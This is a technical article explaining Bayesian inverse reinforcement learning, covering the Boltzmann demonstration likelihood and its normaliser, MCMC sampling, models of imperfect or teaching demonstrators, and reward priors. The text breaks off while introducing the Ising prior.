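# Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning: the demonstration likelihood, reward priors and Markov chain Monte Carlo

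## Background: inferring a reward function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. The observer knows how the environment responds to actions, has a record of the agent's choices, and looks for the reward function that the agent was maximising. Usually many reward functions fit the record, so Bayesian IRL returns a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir, 2007) gave the method its name and its first algorithm. The algorithm combines a standard model of sequential decisions with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of techniques for sampling from distributions that are too complicated to calculate directly.

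### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) models sequential decisions. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. It also has a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. Ramachandran and Amir let the reward depend on the state alone, because behaviour usually carries little information about how much particular actions are worth. With N states, the reward function is then a list of N numbers, or a point in N-dimensional space.

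A policy π assigns an action to every state. Its value V^π(s) is the expected sum of discounted rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows π. The Bellman equation ties the value of each state to the values of the states that come next:

V^π(s) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V^π(s′), summing over s′.

The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the expected value of taking action a once in state s and following π from then on. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state, and its Q-function is written Q*. A policy π is optimal exactly when, in every state s, it picks an action that maximises Q^π(s, a). Computing Q* from a known reward function is called forward planning.

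In an example with two states, A and B, the agent can either stay where it is or move to the other state, and its actions never fail. The reward is 0 in A and 1 in B, and γ is 0.9. An agent that stays in B collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, so V*(B) = 10. From A the best plan is to move at once, which gives V*(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Staying in A for one step before moving is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Leaving B is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, compared with 10 for staying.

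### The inverse problem and its many answers

Forward planning derives behaviour from rewards. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the inverse problem of determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. For example, a biologist can record every flight of a foraging bee but must infer the weight that the bee gives to nectar, distance and danger.

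Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell turned the question into mathematics in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They first described the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, its optimality region. The derivation is short, and Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, goes through its main step. For π to be optimal, the action π(s) must maximise R(s) plus the discounted value of the next state. The term R(s) is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it drops out, and only the expected values of the next states remain to compare. Those values are themselves linear in the rewards, since solving the Bellman equation gives V^π = (I − γT^π)⁻¹R, where T^π is the matrix of transition probabilities under π. Write T^a for the matrix that results from taking action a everywhere. The policy is then optimal if and only if

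(T^π − T^a)(I − γT^π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Each row is a linear inequality in the N unknown rewards. In the two-state example, suppose the observer sees the agent move from A to B and stay there. If the unknown rewards are x for A and y for B, then V(B) = 10y and V(A) = x + 9y, and all the inequalities reduce to y ≥ x. Half of the (x, y) plane satisfies this condition, including the true reward (0, 1) but also (0, 100), (−5, −4) and (3, 3).

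A constant reward is the most awkward case. If every state has the same reward c, every policy earns c/(1 − γ) from every starting point, so every policy is optimal and any behaviour is consistent with the reward. Ng and Russell used the term degeneracy for the existence of so many solutions and treated it as the key difficulty. To choose among the solutions, they preferred reward functions that make the difference in value between the observed policy and suboptimal ones as large as possible, which makes the search a linear programme that can be solved efficiently. They described such preferences as heuristics. The observed behaviour does not itself favour the reward function that this method selects.

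Even if constant rewards are excluded, which is easy to do by hand, different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir give an example with four states in which the agent's policy keeps returning to a state s1. Its action there leads back to s1 with probability 0.4 and to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each. A high reward at s1 explains this behaviour, but so does a high reward at s2 or s3, since the action often leads there. Watching for longer does not remove the ambiguity, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward function unidentified, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch restated in 2021. They also found that if the agent gains a bonus for keeping its choices random, an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by watching the agent pursue the same reward under two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough.

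### Learning the reward and learning to act

How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants. In reward learning, the observer wants the reward function itself. Ramachandran and Amir's examples are models of animal and human learning, and poker programs that could exploit a human opponent's fondness for certain hands. In apprenticeship learning, the observer wants a policy that does well at the demonstrated task, and uses the reward function only to find one. The natural measure of success is then policy loss, the value under the true reward that an agent loses by following a policy other than the optimal one.

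The two aims can rank the same guesses in opposite order. In the two-state example, if the true reward is (0, 1), the guess (0, 100) is off by 99 in the reward of B but gives zero policy loss. The guess (3, 3) is much closer to the truth in Euclidean distance, but under it staying in A forever is as good as any other policy, and an agent that stays there loses the full value of 9.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sought to match a demonstrator's performance without having to recover the demonstrator's reward. Their example was highway driving, where few people could write down how they trade off speed, following distance and lane changes. They assumed a reward of the form w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists known features of a state, such as whether the car has just hit another, and w holds unknown weights. The value of a policy is then w · μ(π),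 where μ(π) is the expected discounted total of each feature. If a learner's totals are within ε of the demonstrator's, its value is also within ε, for every weight vector whose entries have absolute values summing to at most 1. Their algorithm searches for such a match by alternately guessing weights and planning for them, and the guessed weights need not be the demonstrator's. The number of demonstrations that suffices grows slightly faster than in proportion to the number of features and does not depend on the number of states.

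Copying the demonstrator's actions directly would be simpler than inferring a reward function, but Abbeel and Ng argued that a copied driving trajectory is of little use because traffic is different on every drive. Ramachandran and Amir argued more generally that a learner with the reward function can work out a new policy when the environment changes. The learner can also improve on the demonstrator, as in the experiments in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011), which produced policies that served the observed agent's utility better than the agent's own policy did.

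### Bayes' rule for an unknown reward

A Bayesian observer does not choose among the candidate rewards but weighs them. Let D stand for the demonstrations, the recorded state-action pairs. Bayes' rule says that

P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D).

P(R) is the reward prior, the probability of each reward function before the observer sees any demonstrations. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with reward R would have produced the demonstrations D. P(R | D) is the reward posterior, the probability of each reward function given those demonstrations.

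Suppose that only two reward functions are possible in the two-state world, one that favours A and one that favours B, and that the observer initially considers them equally likely. The agent is fallible and takes the better action 80% of the time. After one move from A to B, the posterior probability that the agent favours B is 0.8. If the agent then stays in B, the probability rises to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. A single mistake by the agent would lower it again, but neither reward function would be ruled out. Degeneracy remains, because when two reward functions make the demonstrations equally probable, their posterior odds equal their prior odds, however long the record.

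The denominator P(D) is a sum of two terms when there are two candidate rewards, but it becomes an integral over N dimensions, ∫ P(D | R) P(R) dR, when each of the N states has a continuous reward. A brute-force approximation that tried ten reward levels in each of 16 states would need 10¹⁶ evaluations, each computationally intensive. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that testing a candidate reward requires solving an MDP for its optimal value function, and that this computation scales poorly.

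Calculus doesn't offer a general shortcut either, because the likelihood depends on R through the optimal policy, which changes across reward space. Q* is linear in the rewards within each region where one policy is optimal, but its slope changes at the borders between regions. Each policy could have its own region, and an MDP with 100 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰⁰ policies, roughly 10⁶⁰.

What saves the method is that P(D) is the same for every R. In a comparison of two reward functions it cancels:

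P(R′ | D) / P(R | D) = P(D | R′) P(R′) / [P(D | R) P(R)].

Ramachandran and Amir noted that the normalising constant is hard to compute, but that their sampling algorithm does not need it because it uses only the ratio of the densities at two points.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) replaces the integral with a random walk through reward space. The walk's rule makes the fraction of time it spends in any region approach that region's posterior probability. Averages over the points it visits then approximate averages under the posterior.

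The standard rule is the Metropolis-Hastings step. From the current reward function R, the program draws a proposal R′ from some distribution q(R′ | R), for instance by nudging the reward of one state up or down. With p for the posterior density, it accepts the proposal with probability

min{1, p(R′) q(R | R′) / [p(R) q(R′ | R)]}.

If the program rejects the proposal, it stays at R and adds R to the sample again. When proposing a move is as likely as proposing its reverse, the q terms cancel. The program then always accepts a move to a point of higher density, and accepts a move to a point with a quarter of the current density with probability 1/4. PolicyWalk, the 2007 sampler, is a walk of this kind on a grid of reward vectors.

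The step works because it satisfies detailed balance, meaning that once the walk has settled, it moves from R to R′ as often as from R′ to R. For example, if the program always proposes the other of the two candidates above, whose posterior probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, moves from the more likely candidate occur at a rate of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, and moves back occur at a rate of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Because these rates are equal, a walk that has reached the posterior distribution stays in it. The walk will also approach that distribution from any starting point, provided that proposals can eventually lead from any reward function to any other and the walk does not fall into a strict cycle.

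The walk usually starts from an arbitrary reward function, which may hardly explain the demonstrations, so practitioners discard an initial stretch called the burn-in. Mixing is the speed at which the walk's position stops depending on where it began and comes to cover the whole distribution. Ramachandran and Amir call a chain rapidly mixing if the number of steps to equilibrium is bounded by a polynomial, and they remark that proofs of this are rare. A common cause of slow mixing is a posterior with several separate peaks. The walk may stay near one peak for thousands of steps, and its output will look settled although it has never visited the others.

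Even after burn-in, successive samples are correlated, so a thousand of them hold less information than a thousand independent draws. If ρ₁, ρ₂, … are the correlations between samples one step apart, two steps apart and so on, then n samples estimate an average about as well as n/(1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …)) independent ones. This number is the effective sample size. For example, if the correlation between neighbours is 0.99 and decays geometrically with distance, 10,000 samples are equivalent to about 50 independent ones. Bigger steps reduce the correlation, but the sampler then rejects more of its proposals, and every rejection repeats a sample. In inverse reinforcement learning, the density at each proposed reward depends on Q* for that reward, so a sampler that plans afresh every time would solve 10,000 planning problems to obtain those 50 effective samples.

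### Precursors before 2007

Most of the ingredients were available separately before 2007. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published a classic choice rule in which people choose better options more often, but not always. Each option x has a positive strength v(x), and a person picks it with probability v(x) divided by the total strength of the options on offer. Strengths of 3 and 1 give choices in the ratio 3 to 1, and adding a third option lowers both probabilities but doesn't change their ratio. If v(x) is the exponential of a utility, the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their utilities. The 2007 likelihood has this exponential form, with Q* in place of utility. But Luce's rule alone covers only one choice at a time. It doesn't account for actions whose value lies in what they make possible later, and it doesn't put a probability distribution over the utilities.

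Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit (2001), in *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior*, inferred utilities from a series of decisions. Hansen, Lok and Poulsen (2005), in *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing*, describe this approach as assuming that the agent is rational, so the expected utility of each observed decision must be higher than that of the alternatives. Each decision therefore yields inequalities, which together define a feasible region of utility values, much as Ng and Russell's inequalities do for rewards. The observed agent must not be running a similar learning algorithm, because the observer and the agent could then predict each other's predictions without end.

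The approach used a decision tree, which lays out each sequence of choices and chance events separately and has no reward function over recurring states. It also assumed strict rationality and treated each decision as a set of inequalities on the utilities, so one careless decision can rule out the true utilities or leave no utilities that satisfy every inequality.

Nielsen and Jensen (2004) addressed this weakness in *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior*. They observed that real decision makers are rarely consistent, and that existing methods might then find only a trivial utility function. Their two algorithms treat inconsistent behaviour as random deviation from a true utility function. One learns from a fixed batch of observations, and the other adapts as preferences change. In their experiments, both converged towards the true function even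 from very small sets of observations. However, Nielsen and Jensen used influence diagrams, which represent a fixed, finite sequence of decisions, rather than MDPs, in which an agent may return to the same state indefinitely.

Price and Boutilier (2003) had meanwhile applied Bayesian methods to imitation. In *A Bayesian Approach to Imitation in Reinforcement Learning*, they designed a learner that combines its prior knowledge, its own experience of the environment and what it infers from watching an expert. In another paper that year, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, they studied how observing a mentor speeds up reinforcement learning. The learner uses these observations to find out how the environment behaves and which actions are worth trying. It has its own reward function, which may differ from the mentor's, so it does not need to infer what the mentor's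 reward function is.

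## The 2007 likelihood: a demonstrator who usually picks the better action

The agent in the two-state example takes the better action 80% of the time, no matter how much value it would lose by taking the worse one. In the model that Ramachandran and Amir proposed, the demonstrator is less likely to take an action the more value it would lose by doing so. Each observed choice therefore carries information about the size of the rewards as well as their order.

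### From two assumptions to a formula

Ramachandran and Amir don't specify how the demonstrator arrived at its policy, and they allow the policy to be random. They assume only that the demonstrator is trying to maximise its total reward under R, and that its policy is stationary. The first assumption excludes an agent that takes random actions to explore. The second means that how the agent chooses in a given state doesn't change over time or in response to what it has seen and done before. An agent that had finished learning before the recording began could satisfy both.

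Stationarity lets the observer treat each step separately. Once the reward function and the current state are fixed, earlier choices have no further influence on the next one, so the probability of the whole series of actions is a product:

P(a₁, …, a_k | s₁, …, s_k, R) = P(a₁ | s₁, R) × … × P(a_k | s_k, R).

Each factor needs a formula. An agent that maximises reward looks for the action with the highest Q*, so an action with a higher Q* should be more likely. Ramachandran and Amir made the probability grow exponentially with Q*. Written out in full, the probability of action a in state s is

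P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, a′)), summing over all actions a′.

The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. This formula is known as a softmax, and an agent that follows it is called Boltzmann-rational. The rationality coefficient β, which Ramachandran and Amir write as α, expresses the observer's confidence in the agent's ability to choose well. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and when β is large the agent almost always takes the best one. The odds between two actions are exp(β × the difference in their Q-values). With β = 1, a difference of 1 makes the better action about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and a difference of 2 makes it about 7.4 times as likely.

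The demonstrations also record where each action led, so the probability of those outcomes belongs in the likelihood. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) includes it, so each step contributes P(a | s, R) × T(s, a, s′). The transition probabilities T describe the environment and do not depend on the agent's reward function, so their product is the same for every R and cancels in the posterior. They still affect the posterior through Q*, which depends on them. But the outcome of a chosen action adds no evidence about the reward. If a driver takes the road that is usually faster and meets an accident, the observer judges the choice by the road's expected value.

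### The fork

A small example shows how the likelihood behaves. An agent stands at a fork, where one branch leads to an absorbing state, a state that it can never leave, with a reward of x per step. The other branch leads to an absorbing state with a reward of 0. The fork itself gives no reward, and γ = 0.9. An agent that takes the first branch collects 0.9x + 0.81x + …, which adds up to 9x, so the Q-values of the two branches are 9x and 0. If the observer sees the agent take the first branch once, and β = 1, the likelihood is

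exp(9x) / (exp(9x) + 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−9x)).

| Reward x per step | Probability of taking the first branch |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.989 |
| 1 | 0.9999 |

Seeing the demonstrator choose the first branch once is therefore good evidence against a clearly negative x, but it hardly distinguishes x = 0.5 from x = 1 or x = 100. The likelihood keeps rising towards 1 as x grows, so only the prior stops the posterior from favouring ever larger rewards.

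Mistakes provide information about the magnitude of x that a perfect record lacks. Suppose the observer watches ten separate visits to the fork, and the agent takes the first branch eight times and the second twice. The likelihood now peaks where the model's probability of taking the first branch is 0.8, which happens at 9x = ln 4, or x ≈ 0.15. If x were much larger, two mistakes in ten visits would be very improbable.

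### Two properties of the likelihood

Adding the same constant c to every reward leaves the likelihood unchanged. The agent receives the extra c at every step whatever it does, so every Q-value rises by c/(1 − γ). This multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(βc/(1 − γ)), which cancels. More generally, the likelihood depends only on differences between the Q-values of actions in the same state. If the fork itself gave a reward, the Q-values of both branches would rise by the same amount, so no number of visits would reveal the size of that reward.

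In the two-state world of the previous section, the advantage of the better action is 0.9 × (y − x) in both states, where x and y are the rewards of A and B. At β = 1, the reward functions (0, 1) and (−5, −4) both give each observed action a probability of 0.71. They differ by a constant, so demonstrations cannot distinguish them. The constant reward (3, 3) makes all actions equally good, so it gives each one a probability of 0.5. The softmax likelihood therefore partly solves the problem of constant rewards. After ten steps of consistent behaviour with two available actions, a constant reward has a likelihood of 1/1024, while a reward function that gives the observed actions a large enough advantage has a likelihood close to 1.

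The likelihood also depends on β and the rewards only through their product. If every reward doubles, every Q-value doubles, and halving β restores the original probabilities. At the fork, x = 0.2 with β = 1 gives the first branch a probability of 0.86, and so does x = 0.1 with β = 2. The eight-in-ten record therefore determines only that βx ≈ 0.15. An agent with small rewards and a high β is indistinguishable from one with large rewards and a low β, unless the prior or some other information fixes β or the scale of the rewards. Most applications set β by hand.

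### The missing denominator

In their 2007 paper, Ramachandran and Amir give the probability of one step as exp(βQ*) divided by a normaliser Zᵢ, which they do not write out as a sum over actions. They give the probability of the whole record as exp(βE)/Z, where E is the sum of the Q*-values of all observed actions, and call Z a normalising constant. When they apply Bayes' rule, they merge Z with P(D) into one new constant, which they then drop.

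Dropping P(D) is harmless because it cancels. But Z is the product of the sums over actions at each step, and it generally changes when the rewards change. The correct ratio between the likelihoods of R′ and R is

exp(β[E(R′) − E(R)]) × Z(R)/Z(R′),

and the second factor cannot be left out. Suppose that γ = 0.9, β = 1 and the record has ten steps. Adding 0.1 to every reward raises every Q-value by 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, so E rises by 10. Without the normaliser, the likelihood grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, although the new reward function predicts exactly the same behaviour as the old one. With the normaliser the factor is 1. A sampler that ignored Z would drift towards the highest rewards that the prior allows.

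Leaving out the denominator also removes the comparison between the two branches. Suppose the second branch of the fork is worth y per step instead of 0. The correct likelihood of taking the first branch is 1/(1 + exp(−9(x − y))), which falls as y rises. Without the denominator, the expression is exp(9x), which doesn't contain y, so seeing the agent reject the second branch would give no information about what that branch was worth.

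The likelihood is correct as printed if Z is read as shorthand for a quantity that depends on R. But Ramachandran and Amir also drop the normaliser in their proof that the sampler converges quickly, where they work with βE alone. The published formulas do not show whether the program used in their experiments dropped it too. Including it would have taken little extra computation, since the program already calculated the Q-values of all actions in all states.

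An example from robotics shows the error. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) describes a robot that must learn whether a person wants a cup held horizontally or vertically. The two candidate reward functions have different scales. Holding the cup horizontally scores −5 under the "horizontal" reward, where it is the best possible choice, and about −1.57 under the "vertical" reward, where it is the worst. Suppose the person holds the cup horizontally, both rewards have equal prior probability, and β = 1. If the robot compares only the raw scores, it gives the horizontal reward a probability of about 3%. Dividing by the normalisers raises this to 95%. Without the normalisers, the robot becomes more certain of the wrong answer as β grows.

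Hoegerman and Losey proved that a program can ignore the normaliser if it is the same for all candidate rewards. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, with weight vectors of length 1, the normaliser is the same only if the feature totals of all possible trajectories form a sphere centred on zero. Few real tasks satisfy that condition. They also simulated people teaching a robot arm to push a box, close a door and pour coffee, with 100 people per task and three demonstrations from each. Ignoring the normaliser gave the largest error in the inferred reward in every task. *Inverse Reward Design*, a 2017 paper on inferring a designer's real goal from the reward function they wrote, describes the normaliser as a calibration that keeps the inference from favouring reward functions that merely raise the score of every trajectory.

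With a short list of actions, the normaliser is a sum of a few terms. In Hoegerman and Losey's setting, it is an integral over all the motions a person could have demonstrated, which a program must approximate. In their cup example, approximating it with an average over randomly sampled motions worked better when β was low, and using the score of the single best motion worked better when β was high. Hoegerman and Losey avoided the integral by running a second, inner Markov chain for each proposed reward. This chain generates an artificial demonstration, and comparing it with the real ones makes the normalisers cancel. The method had the smallest error in all three simulated tasks.

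### Why an exponential?

In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011), Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis called the 2007 likelihood an "ad hoc choice" and probably the weakest point of the method. They acknowledged that a maximum-entropy argument might justify it, but noted that the existing maximum-entropy method did not use the value function in this way. Their alternative makes the assumption about behaviour explicit. The observer chooses one prior for the reward function and another for the agent's policy given that reward function. The softmax is then one option among many. The observer could instead assume, for example, that the policy falls short of the optimum by at most a certain amount. They also proved that the transition probabilities cancel under any such prior.

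The criticism of the 2007 argument is fair. Ramachandran and Amir justify the exponential form by saying that it agrees with their assumptions and is easy to work with, but many other increasing functions of Q* would also agree with those assumptions. The exponential does have an advantage they did not mention, since adding a constant to all rewards leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. If agents chose actions in proportion to Q* itself, adding a constant would change their behaviour, and negative Q-values would produce meaningless probabilities.

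Even with the denominator in place, the likelihood uses Q*, which assumes that the agent acts optimally after the current action, although the model allows for mistakes at every later step. This inconsistency matters little when β is large, because mistakes are then rare. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) keeps the softmax but calculates the Q-values by soft value iteration, which replaces the maximum over future actions with a smooth approximation.

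Most later researchers kept the exponential and wrote out the sum over actions. Choi and Kim (2011) did so in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and presented the result as the 2007 likelihood. Bajgar and colleagues use the same formula, as does *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) describe this model, Boltzmann rationality, as the most prominent model of behaviour in the field.

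### Scoring whole trajectories

The maximum-entropy model, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, applies the exponential to complete trajectories instead of single actions. Among the distributions over trajectories that match the average feature totals in the demonstrations, the model uses the one with the highest entropy, which adds the fewest assumptions beyond that match. In a deterministic environment, the probability of a trajectory is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The 2007 paper has no such derivation for its exponential.

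At the fork, where each branch allows only one continuation, the two models agree if both discount rewards in the same way. They differ when one branch offers more continuations. Suppose the first branch splits again into two paths, the second doesn't split, and all three complete paths have the same total reward. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of 1/3, so the agent takes the first branch two times out of three. In the 2007 model, the branches have equal Q-values, so the agent takes each half the time. An observer who uses the wrong model will mistake the effect of the number of paths for a preference, or a preference for that effect.

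The two models differ more in random environments. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the environment's dynamics then also influence the distribution over trajectories. If the probability of a trajectory is proportional to its transition probabilities times the exponential of its reward, lucky outcomes raise the probability of the action that preceded them. For example, suppose a safe action always earns 2, and a gamble earns 4 or 0 with equal probability. Their expected values are equal, so under the 2007 model with β = 1 the agent chooses each half the time. The trajectory model weights the safe action by e² ≈ 7.4 and the gamble by (e⁴ + e⁰)/2 ≈ 27.8, so it predicts that the agent will gamble 79% of the time. The 2007 model is more sensible for demonstrators who cannot control their luck.

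### Mostly reliable demonstrators

Both models assume that every part of the record is equally trustworthy. But unfiltered data often consists of mostly near-optimal behaviour and a small part that is badly wrong. *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (Zheng, Liu and Ni, 2014) models this pattern by giving each observed action its own reliability between 0 and 1, which replaces β in the softmax. An action with reliability 0 has the same probability under every reward function, so it does not affect the result.

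At the fork with x = 0.5, the ordinary model at β = 1 gives the worthless branch a probability of only 0.011. A few choices of that branch by careless agents can therefore sharply lower the estimate of x. If the observer instead assigns those agents a reliability near 0, each of their choices has a probability of about 0.5 whatever x is, so the remaining choices determine the estimate.

The observer doesn't know which actions are unreliable, so Zheng and colleagues infer the reliabilities along with the rewards. They express each reliability as exp(−u²) and give u a Laplace prior, whose sharp peak at zero keeps most reliabilities near 1 and whose long tails allow a few to fall close to 0. Their program alternates between estimating the reliabilities for the current reward function and running PolicyWalk to update the reward function.

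They tested the method on gridworlds, in which an agent moves between the squares of a board, and made 10% of the trajectories anomalous. The method recovered the rewards more accurately than the 2007 method and was better at identifying the anomalous trajectories. Replacing the Laplace prior with a Gaussian one, which has lighter tails, gave worse results. The simulated agents followed the softmax with varying reliability, so the test shows how well the method works when its assumptions hold.

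Zheng and colleagues also used taxi data from Shenzhen, covering about 500 road segments and more than 3,000 trips. Most of the training trips carried passengers, but 10% were by empty taxis or made obvious detours. The robust method predicted the routes of held-out passenger trips better than the 2007 method did. The experiment could measure only prediction, because no one knows how drivers actually weigh each road. The word "noise" may not fit the empty taxis, since their drivers were looking for passengers and may have been acting sensibly for a different reward function. When such groups are large, a model with several reward functions is more natural. The 2026 nonparametric method lets the reward weights differ between trajectories.

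### Demonstrators who are teaching

A person who knows that someone is watching may act to inform the observer as well as to perform the task. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, asked 60 people to move to one of three possible goals on a grid. Some only had to reach the goal, and others had to show a partner where it was. Those showing a partner took the route that ruled out the other goals on an average of 1.82 of three trials per goal, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach it. In a second experiment, with coloured tiles that could be safe or dangerous, people who were teaching took detours across safe colours and walked back and forth between them.

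Such behaviour violates the 2007 assumptions in two ways. First, the teacher maximises what the observer learns, so it may take a detour that only delays the payoff, which would count as a mistake under the task's reward function. Second, the steps are not independent, because the teacher chooses the whole path for what it conveys. Ho and colleagues model this by making a path's probability proportional to a power of the posterior probability that an ordinary observer would give to the true reward after seeing the path.

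Even so, a standard algorithm that interpreted the paths literally, as if people were only doing the task, learned the rewards better from people who were teaching than from people who were not. Correcting for teaching can help further, but it is risky if the person was not teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that when a person and a robot share the same payoff, the literal interpretation is more robust to a wrong assumption about whether the person is teaching, and their experiments with human data supported this result. An observer who doesn't know whether the demonstrator is teaching therefore has a good reason to keep the ordinary likelihood.

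Instructions can also change how well a person demonstrates different parts of a task. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with people who neglect some features in their first demonstrations, then demonstrate again after a robot points out what they missed. A single β cannot describe both sets of demonstrations, so the method uses a separate rationality value for each feature, with high values for the features the person was asked to attend to.

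Corrections raise a similar problem. In Hoegerman and Losey's study with ten users, people who physically corrected a robot arm often tried to fix mistakes in their previous correction. Treating the corrections as connected, rather than independent, reduced the error in the inferred reward.

### Demonstrators who change

Stationarity fails when an agent's preferences shift with time. Skalse and Abate study agents that discount hyperbolically, so that a reward t steps away has a weight of, for example, 1/(1 + t) instead of γ^t. In one of their examples, an agent can buy a gym membership, exercise and then enjoy the benefit, with rewards of −1, −16 and 30. At the start the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. One step later, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent goes home instead. An observer who assumes exponential discounting must treat one of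 these choices as a mistake, or conclude that the agent finds buying a membership rewarding in itself. Skalse and Abate prove that for agents with non-exponential discounting, behaviour alone generally isn't enough to identify the correct optimal policy.

An agent that is still learning has constant preferences but a changing policy. Suppose that an agent new to the fork takes the worthless branch on two of its first four visits, learns that the branch is worthless, and then takes the better branch six times in a row. The 2007 likelihood depends only on the totals, eight choices to two, so it peaks at x ≈ 0.15. The last six choices alone would support any large x. The observer underestimates how strongly the agent prefers the better branch because the likelihood attributes the early mistakes to a weak preference instead of ignorance.

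Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, worked out what an observer can still infer in such cases. They first considered a no-regret learner, whose average loss per step compared with the best policy shrinks to zero. The observer can match this learner's performance by predicting that the best action in each state is the one the learner last took there. But no algorithm is guaranteed to recover the sizes of the rewards. For any algorithm, the observer's total error grows in proportion to the number of steps on at least one no-regret learner.

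An observer can infer the rewards more easily if the learner's choices approach those of a Boltzmann-rational agent, which keeps making mistakes but makes them less often when they lose more reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the observer can then estimate the rewards by finding the values whose softmax probabilities match the action frequencies so far, and that the average error shrinks as the observer sees more actions. The observer must fix the sum of the rewards beforehand, because adding the same constant to every reward would leave the frequencies unchanged. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that some algorithm can predict this learner's eventual action probabilities with a total error that grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

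## Reward priors: uniform, Gaussian, Laplacian, Beta and Ising

In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the reward prior expresses the observer's assumptions about the rewards before seeing any demonstrations. Demonstrations cannot confirm or refute some of these assumptions, such as a fixed sum of the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir proposed six priors and matched them to different kinds of task. The choice of prior matters most when demonstrations are few, but for some features of the reward function it matters however many there are.

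### Priors that treat each state separately

When the observer has no other information, Ramachandran and Amir assume that the rewards of all states come independently from the same distribution. They justify this by the principle of maximum entropy, which favours the distribution that adds the fewest assumptions. The prior for the whole reward function is then a product of N identical factors, so the observer need only choose a density for the reward r of a single state.

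For an observer with no opinion about the rewards, they suggest the uniform prior

P(r) = 1/(2Rmax) for −Rmax ≤ r ≤ Rmax, and 0 elsewhere.

A uniform prior over bounded rewards requires choosing the bound Rmax. To avoid this choice, Ramachandran and Amir suggest trying the improper uniform prior, P(R) = 1 for every reward function. It is called improper because its density integrates to infinity instead of 1, so it isn't a probability distribution. Statisticians use such priors only when the resulting posterior has a finite integral.

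In many real tasks most states have negligible rewards. For these, Ramachandran and Amir recommend a Gaussian or a Laplacian prior:

Gaussian: P(r) = exp(−r²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π))

Laplacian: P(r) = exp(−|r|/b) / (2b)

The Gaussian and Laplacian densities both peak at zero, but the Laplacian has a sharp point instead of a rounded top, and longer tails. With the same standard deviation, the Laplacian gives a state a 13% chance of a reward within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero, compared with 8% for the Gaussian. It also makes rewards more than three standard deviations from zero about five times as likely. The Laplacian therefore suits tasks with a few important states and many that hardly matter. It also connects the method to Ng and Russell's algorithm. In the 2007 paper, the Laplacian has 2σ in the exponent and 1/(2σ) in front, so it integrates to 2 instead of 1. This doesn't affect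 the sampler, because constant factors cancel in its ratios.

For planning problems, in which a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low or negative ones, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1/2:

P(r) ∝ 1/√[(r/Rmax)(1 − r/Rmax)] for 0 < r < Rmax.

This density is U-shaped and rises to infinity at both ends. About 20% of the probability lies in the lowest tenth of the range and another 20% in the highest tenth. The density only partly fits the description of the task, because it rules out negative rewards and its symmetry implies as many goal states as worthless ones, about 20 of each in a world of 100 states. A Beta distribution with unequal parameters, such as 0.1 and 0.9, which give a mean of a tenth of Rmax, would better describe a world with few goals.

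### The Ising prior and the adventure games

Independent priors ignore any similarity between states. Similarity matters in Ramachandran and Amir's example of an adventure game, in which an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. Each state has a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the agent has a key and whether a door is locked. Two states are neighbours if they differ in a single feature. Neighbours often have similar rewards. For example, once the agent has picked up the treasure, it no longer matters whether the door is locked.

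To express this, they borrowed the Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets whose atoms tend to align with their neighbours:

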